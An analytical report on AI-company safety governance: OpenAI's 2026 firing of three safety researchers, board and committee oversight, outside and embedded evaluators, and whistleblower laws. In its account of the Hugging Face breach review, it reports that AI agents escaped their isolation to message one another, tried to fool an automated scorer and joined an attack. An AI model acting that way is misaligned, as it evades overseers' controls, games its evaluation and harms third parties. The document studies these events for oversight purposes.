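On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the breach independently. Balesni also worked across companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models. Wang was a program manager and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

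The investigation of the three researchers reportedly began after The Information published an article on September 1 about a technique in Astra that made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked design details. In September, its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarized a Wall Street Journal investigation. The team found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had examined the breach alongside METR.

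Each of the three said they were given a different reason for losing their job. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it once she no longer needed it.

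On October 8 the dismissed employees published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied giving The Information its story and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or limiting METR's work, and said the company's handling of the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

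OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo sent before the letter became public. In the memo, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

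OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It may have good reasons, since a detailed account could reveal the secrets it wants to protect or expose it to a lawsuit. The three have not shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted to punish them for their views on safety. They also can't easily prove what they didn't send, because the relevant messages may no longer exist. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, so using them is weak evidence of leaking.

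Some of the facts fit both accounts. Korbak's job required him to talk to outsiders, which gave him more opportunity than most employees to tell them too much. Both sides may agree that his conversations with METR were part of the reason, but disagree about whether he went beyond what the job allowed. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing his instructions and what he said.

OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending board members a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns.

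On October 29, 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the latest dismissals. They asked him to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported a part of the letter that may matter more for judging how OpenAI treats warnings. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

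If the lawmakers' account is right, two employees challenged part of the company's plan and failed to change it. Leadership heard their advice, gave a reason and carried on. OpenAI has since provided some evidence that the advice was good. At the end of October it said that when it replayed the breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. But the company built those monitors after it knew what had happened, and earlier ones might have missed it. The lawmakers' account does not identify either employee as one of the three whom OpenAI later dismissed.

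### Why a dismissal can deter other people

Colleagues have to decide whether it is safe to speak up, and they usually know much less about a dismissal than either side does. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the company punishes critics. She thinks that in a given year, a company that punishes critics has a 30% chance of dismissing well-known safety researchers for mishandling information, while a company that doesn't has a 10% chance, because some researchers really do break the rules. After such a dismissal, she should raise her 20% to

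(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 43%

She should do this even if the dismissal was justified, as long as she can't see the evidence. If a company that punishes critics would dismiss one critic in ten, and losing her job would cost her $1 million in pay and shares, the expected cost of speaking up has risen from $20,000 to $43,000. Some people would then decide that a moderate doubt about a test result was not worth mentioning, so executives would learn less from a team's silence.

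Vague grounds add to this effect. Employees who know only that a colleague talked to METR in the wrong way, and not which message broke which rule, can't tell what kind of message to avoid. They may not talk to METR at all, or may do so only with a lawyer present. That would make outside evaluators less useful even if OpenAI gave them all the access it had promised.

A company can also punish critics for violations they really committed. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 employees have broken some rule on sensitive information. If it examines only the phones of its 20 most outspoken critics, it will probably find about two violators. It can dismiss them while the other 98 keep their jobs. To detect this, an investigator would need to know how the company chose whom to examine and how it treated similar violations by employees who had not criticized it. OpenAI's search for the source of a news article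 could be a neutral reason to question people who knew about the design, but the public does not know how many others the company questioned.

A rule against dismissing anyone who has raised a concern would also be bad. Employees could protect themselves from any investigation by filing a complaint first, and AI companies need to keep some secrets, including ones that would help others build dangerous models. Free Press Journal noted that, weeks before the dismissals, police had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. An incident like that gives a company reason to be strict about information, whatever it thinks of its safety researchers.

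Nobody has measured how much the October dismissals deterred other staff. The three researchers say colleagues are afraid, but they have an interest in saying so, and the most frightened people are the least likely to confirm it in public. Some of the caution predates the dismissals. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI could learn more by having an outside firm anonymously ask safety staff whether they had held back a concern in the past three months. The survey would be especially useful if OpenAI then told staff which rules their former colleagues had broken and repeated it.

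## Boards and outside reviewers

When executives control a safety team's jobs and budget, the team is in a stronger position if someone else also reads its reports. Executives who reject a warning must then expect to explain their decision to the board, a regulator or the public.

Suppose launching on time is worth 10 units to an executive, and a reprimand from the board would be a loss of 40. The board would reprimand the executive for 10% of the well-founded overrides it sees and 60% of the weak ones. If it sees every override, the executive's expected loss is 4 for a well-founded override and 24 for a weak one, so only the well-founded one is worth the risk. If it sees only one override in five, the expected losses fall to 0.8 and 4.8, and both are worth the risk. A board can therefore discourage bad overrides without approving every launch, provided it reliably hears about them.

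An executive who must report overrides to the board has more reason to persuade the forecasting team to soften its advice before it is final. If the team agrees to write "moderate concern" instead of "do not launch", there is no override to report. Directors who want to know what safety staff think have to ask them before the launch, with no managers in the room.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's stated reason, quoted in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors had the legal right to dismiss him because they ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote.

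Within days of Altman's removal, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI's board had formal authority but little real authority, because it could not run the company without the staff. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the directors gave them almost no explanation to weigh against that money. The board might have kept more of them on its side if it had shown them its evidence.

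The crisis is weaker evidence about safety warnings than people often assume. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in 2024 that the previous board dismissed Sam Altman because trust had broken down, not because it was concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products. But the distrust was partly about what the board was told. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer during the crisis, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Dupré reports that she said Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. If she is right, a review that looked compulsory depended on the chief executive's word.

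Firing a chief executive is also far too drastic a response to most safety disagreements. Directors with the power to delay a single model can act without risking the whole company.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its nine members were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, two other outside directors, chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness and security (OpenAI, 2024). Altman and his employees therefore held six of the nine seats, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. This made it hard for the committee to oppose Altman, though it was well placed to understand the company's safety work.

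That September, Altman and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee's powers became part of a legal settlement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reviewed individually. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which still appoints the company's directors. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. Its chair may observe meetings of the company's board but may not sit on it. When the company's directors decide on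 safety and security, they may consider only the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests.

On paper, this gives the committee the veto that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group lacks. But OpenAI has not published the contract behind it or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". As of September 2026, the company's Preparedness Framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

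In May 2026 court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" twice. He added that its requests for more data before a final review had often delayed a model too, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that anyone with a formal safety role at OpenAI has changed a planned launch date. The case nearly meets the test for a successful challenge, since there was a plan, contrary advice and a delay, which usually has some downside for the company. But Kolter did not identify the models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them, and a three-day wait for a missing test would be a much smaller achievement than a month's wait over a disputed risk. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee or that it asked for little. It is also unclear whether a warning from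 staff prompted either request. If one did, the committee served its purpose as a second audience for staff.

Staff seem to deserve the credit for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company acted on concerns its researchers had voiced. This makes it more likely that staff successfully challenged leadership, but doesn't prove that they did.

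The committee's main weakness is probably its access to information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Under the 2025 terms, the company must supply the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs, so the committee relies on the company for the staff to oversee it, much as a safety team depends on its sponsor.

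OpenAI's board committee may also hear of a problem too late to object. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by its AI agents to a hacking evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI resumed this kind of testing on July 7, after a server crash, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. The directors would have had about ten days to hear of the problem, understand it and object. The public does not know whether anyone told them. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

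Most directors on the committee's parent board also have divided duties. Eleven directors run the nonprofit, and nine also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board. Two other directors who joined in July run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Directors can still vote to delay a model, but most of those whose support Kolter would need in a serious dispute are also responsible for the company's business.

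### Anthropic's Trust and its outside reviews

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares with the right to elect some directors, and eventually a majority. The Trust chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It can therefore influence who will judge future launches, but choosing directors is too slow to be much help to a forecaster warning about next month's model. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent.

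Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy involves the Trust more directly in particular decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the Trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report when Anthropic's decision to proceed relies partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals have similar ones. Requiring outside approval here is sensible because executives under commercial pressure will find the argument attractive and safety staff will find it hard to rebut. But Anthropic's management decides whether the company is relying on the argument, and therefore whether approval is required. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler commitment, that the board should approve every deployment above a certain level of capability.

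Kolter described two delays, but no comparable delay by the Trust has become public. The Trust or the directors it chose may have influenced launches in private, which outsiders would not see.

The February version of the policy promised outside review of a Risk Report only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. A model is highly capable if it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The reviewer must also judge whether the redactions change the report's conclusions. The Trust can now request a review and approve the reviewer, so management no longer controls both whether a review happens and who conducts it.

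Anthropic has gone beyond the minimum. METR has reviewed two of its risk assessments and, separately, the speed-up in its research. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have passed an early warning threshold, and an internal forecaster who agrees can now cite that view to executives. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment of Anthropic's research also prompted calls for new regulation. None of these reviews is known to have delayed a launch.

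### The review of the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what the models had done. The three describe their findings and working conditions in detail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

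The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days. The extra time changed the result. They substantially revised their report after each return visit, and the number of transcripts of agents' activity they had grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

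The reviewers could not query the main model involved, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's records, so they had to request each set of data. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run Sol, and the reviewers warned that they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the general terms of the engagement, but the reviewers could say whether it had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where noted.

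The review's biggest limit was its choice of questions. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven, nearly all about the models' behavior. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, or earlier incidents during training. It therefore could not establish who at OpenAI had known about the danger, what they had advised or why the company had carried on. House Democrats later wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier. An investigation of the company's decisions could have checked that claim.

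In a letter to Altman on September 9, 2026, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited New York Times reporting that OpenAI had dictated the audit's terms and supplied data from a single week. He also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by AI agents on an abandoned German website, which suggested that the problem was wider than OpenAI had disclosed.

The reviewers' account largely supports the point about dates. OpenAI set a window of 18 days, but nearly all the data came from the last seven. The account is more favorable to OpenAI on cooperation, because the company invited the reviewers back twice and provided more data when they asked. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both judgments can be right, since a company can share evidence generously on the questions it has agreed to and still exclude the more embarrassing ones.

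Among other questions, Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had told the Safety and Security Committee about the breaches, and whether the company or the board had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He wanted answers by September 24. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

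Anthropic had already pledged to admit evaluators on those terms. On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix the problems assessors found before the assessors published them. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit if it were published before it was fixed. It makes less sense for a finding that a model is not ready to launch, since the launch might happen while the assessor waits.

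OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI systems, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of models, will give its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

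The four outside assessors in OpenAI's pilot have less access than its employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise.

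For an internal team with an unwelcome warning, the rules on who may talk to Apollo matter most. OpenAI has approved a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything of substance. An employee who fears the company's reaction would therefore reveal themselves to OpenAI by trying to talk to Apollo. OpenAI has a fair reason to control who passes secrets to outsiders, but it could have let assessors receive safety concerns in confidence and kept the restriction for other subjects.

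Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. These rights are valuable because readers can draw their own conclusions when they know that the company refused to confirm a claim, which they couldn't do if the claim were silently deleted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

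The pilots are too new to show whether an assessor's finding can change a launch. The published terms do not give assessors the power to put a launch on hold.

### Whether invited reviewers are independent

An outside reviewer who annoys leadership can lose the next invitation, much as an employee can lose a salary. Reviewers chosen and admitted by the company therefore share some of the internal team's dependence, even if they refuse its money, as METR did. They may also hope for other business from the company. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but a reviewer that might receive such an offer has a reason to stay on friendly terms with the company.

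A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this conflict of interest can be. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less.

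The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. It is also easier to recheck a measurement of chimney smoke than a judgment about whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough. But the result is strong evidence that how an auditor is chosen and who pays the fee can corrupt a review that looks independent.

Outside reviewers of AI companies have some advantages over Gujarat's auditors. They publish long reports that other experts can criticize, and organizations such as METR work with several companies, so one angry client is less of a threat. METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public and kept its access. The safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October feared that the company would end or narrow METR's work there. METR was still among the four assessors a month later, so OpenAI had not ended its work.

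Reviewers' dependence on the company seems to affect what they examine more than how honestly they report it. Wijk and colleagues were frank about what they found and what they couldn't see, but OpenAI had agreed to the questions beforehand. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their report wanted AI companies to give reviewers the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes. The board can demand evidence and chooses its own questions. It lets airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts, because they know the equipment best, but keeps them out of its analysis.

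OpenAI supports making independent audits compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A law could require audits but still let companies choose and pay their auditors, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

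## Whistleblower law and public resignation

An employee who fails to persuade executives and the board can still take the warning to a government agency or the press, or resign and publicly explain why. Few do, but executives know it could happen, and this affects how they treat internal warnings.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman analyzed this kind of bargaining in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because leaders have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organization, makes people complain before they leave, but people so loyal that they would never leave can't pressure leaders by threatening to go.

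For example, a researcher asks for a one-week delay that would cost the company $5 million. Her resignation would cost it $20 million in lost work and bad publicity. Even an executive who thinks she is wrong should agree if the chance that she will resign over a refusal is above 25%. If she would have to give up $2 million in shares to leave, the executive may put that chance at only 10% and refuse. The cost of leaving therefore affects her influence even if she never resigns.

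Critics who carry out a threat to resign weaken those who remain. Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even while trucks were taking their business. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so few were left to complain loudly. A safety department can lose its critics in the same way. Suppose 20 of its 100 members are outspoken, and each year 30% of the outspoken members leave but only 5% of the others. If one in five replacements is outspoken, the department will have about 11 outspoken members after three years and eventually only 4, even if leadership dismisses no one.

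Staying to object can also fail. Hirschman discussed US officials who opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. They became the government's official doubters, and colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them, much as groups in experiments discounted a devil's advocate. Resigning doesn't protect someone who fears an AI catastrophe either, because the disaster would harm former employees too. The worse they expect it to be, the stronger their reason to stay and try to prevent it, so they may stay long after they have stopped having any effect.

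### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some AI employees who report dangers. According to AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, the law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The special protections are for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that this leaves out contractors, outside auditors and many of a company's own staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The definition fits an internal risk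 forecasting team quite well, because assessing such risks is its job, but it probably excludes an engineer who notices something alarming while training a model.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A risk qualifies as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

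As Luskin argued, whistleblowers would have to show more than a good-faith belief, but the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", so an employee can meet the standard and still turn out to be wrong. A bigger obstacle is how severe the danger must be. An OpenAI employee who had reported weak monitoring before the Hugging Face breach would have needed reason to expect something far worse than what happened. A court might have accepted that a model able to break into one company could break into a more important one, but the employee would have had to risk reporting without knowing whether a court would agree.

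Many serious concerns fall far short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would probably not have protected her warning as a report of catastrophic risk, because harm to children that accumulates over many conversations is not a single incident of the kind the law lists.

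A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company publicly denied a danger that its own tests had found, a forecaster there could therefore report it to the state's attorney general. Exxon's scientists had no such protection when the company publicly cast doubt on their findings. However, SB 53 exempts statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, so an honest dispute over a forecast would not be a violation.

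The company writes the framework, so it largely decides which promises an employee can hold it to. For example, OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a Critical model. If only its Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, an employee who reports that OpenAI failed to halt development may not be reporting a violation.

Under SB 53's new section, the employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The section would therefore not by itself have protected the conversations with METR over which Tomek Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI.

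Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who filed a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. Directors therefore learn regularly what staff are worried about, but they may not see a report until after a launch. If an employee had filed a report on the day OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, the company could legally have waited until two months after the launch to share it with the directors. The law also doesn't require companies to publish their reporting policies, and in December 2025 four of the six major AI companies had not, according to AIWI.

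SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who is dismissed, for example, must show that reporting was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance it would have, the company loses, although it would win under the ordinary "more likely than not" standard. A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether retaliation would deter other staff. But Luskin notes that SB 53 does not mention back pay or damages, so it is unclear how much a successful employee would recover under it.

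Reporting a danger doesn't oblige anyone to stop the launch. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. In the earlier example, delay cost $50 million, so the maximum fine for a single violation, even if it were guaranteed, would have been 2% of what the company saved by launching on time. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit might worry executives more than the fine.

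Nobody appears to have tested SB 53's whistleblower protections in court yet. In a related case, Devin Kim sued xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, and its parent, SpaceX. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it. Kim alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately comment. If Kim's account is accurate, Ba prevented a warning from reaching leaders who might have welcomed it.

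Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, and he is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. His lawyers wrote that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". California's general whistleblower law, which still applies to AI employees SB 53 doesn't cover, protects reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who relies on it has an incentive to describe a danger as a future violation of the law.

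Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information every year about covered employees' reports. This will give outsiders their first official figures on how often safety staff at these companies report concerns to the state.

### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but has no whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that legislators removed them from an earlier draft. The final version requires safety plans, transparency reports and disclosure of safety incidents within 72 hours. The governor signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's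 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The omission matters less because New York's general labor law already protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. That law sets no minimum number of deaths. But employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, and most frontier AI staff work outside New York.

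The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its 2025 Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

The Code's safety chapter asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. This gives forecasters an official reason to write down numbers that someone can later check. Ignoring the forecast also becomes riskier for executives, since a regulator may ask why the company wasn't ready for something it had predicted. But a company can satisfy the requirement with a very wide range, and the Code doesn't require the forecasting team to agree with the estimate its employer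 submits.

The Code also calls for companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include enough independence for risk assessors, and no retaliation against workers who give the authorities well-founded information about serious risks. These provisions are a direct attempt by European regulators to address sponsor dependence. But the wording leaves companies a lot of discretion, and a requirement for "enough" computing power would be as hard to enforce as OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team.

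Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and others. An organization that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If nobody takes appropriate action, or if the danger to the public is imminent, a person can go to the press and still be protected. SB 53's new section has no equivalent protection for going to the press.

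The Directive covers breaches of EU law and attempts to defeat its purpose, but not dangerous but lawful conduct. This gap may be small for frontier models because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could argue that failing to address a known danger is a breach. However, OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in California, where an employee would struggle to enforce European employment rights. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but British law has protected reports of danger to anyone's health or safety since the late 1990s.

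### Bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Each statute protects reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most AI safety warnings don't qualify. Sayidali and colleagues point out that an employee who had warned a government agency before the Hugging Face breach would have had no clear federal protection.

Senator Charles Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. This standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required them to show that a catastrophe was likely. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration, a practice SB 53 permits.

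In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The draft Great American AI Act, a broader law, includes its own version. None of these had become law by late August. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a separate bill, drawn from the Great American AI Act draft, that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers.

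| | California (SB 53) | New York (general labor law) | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff who assess or manage critical safety risks | Current and former employees, some contractors | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Current and former employees, contractors |
| Protection for warnings about lawful dangers | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, if substantial and specific | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU law | Yes, if substantial and specific |

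Employees also gain whistleblower protection when their company lists on the stock market. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a superior, a federal agency or a member of Congress, and it offers them back pay and reinstatement if they are fired for it. Anthropic went public in the fall of 2026, so an employee there who believes the company has misled investors about the danger of its models can now use this law. The law doesn't help if the company has described the danger accurately and decided to accept it.

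### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to make the promise when he left in April. He stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After press reports about the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would change its exit paperwork. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

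OpenAI did change its decision, and this made resignation a more useful threat, because people could now leave and explain why without losing their savings. But the decision concerned the terms on which people left and had no direct effect on any launch or training run. Kokotajlo also needed press coverage, because OpenAI would have had less reason to give in if he had refused quietly.

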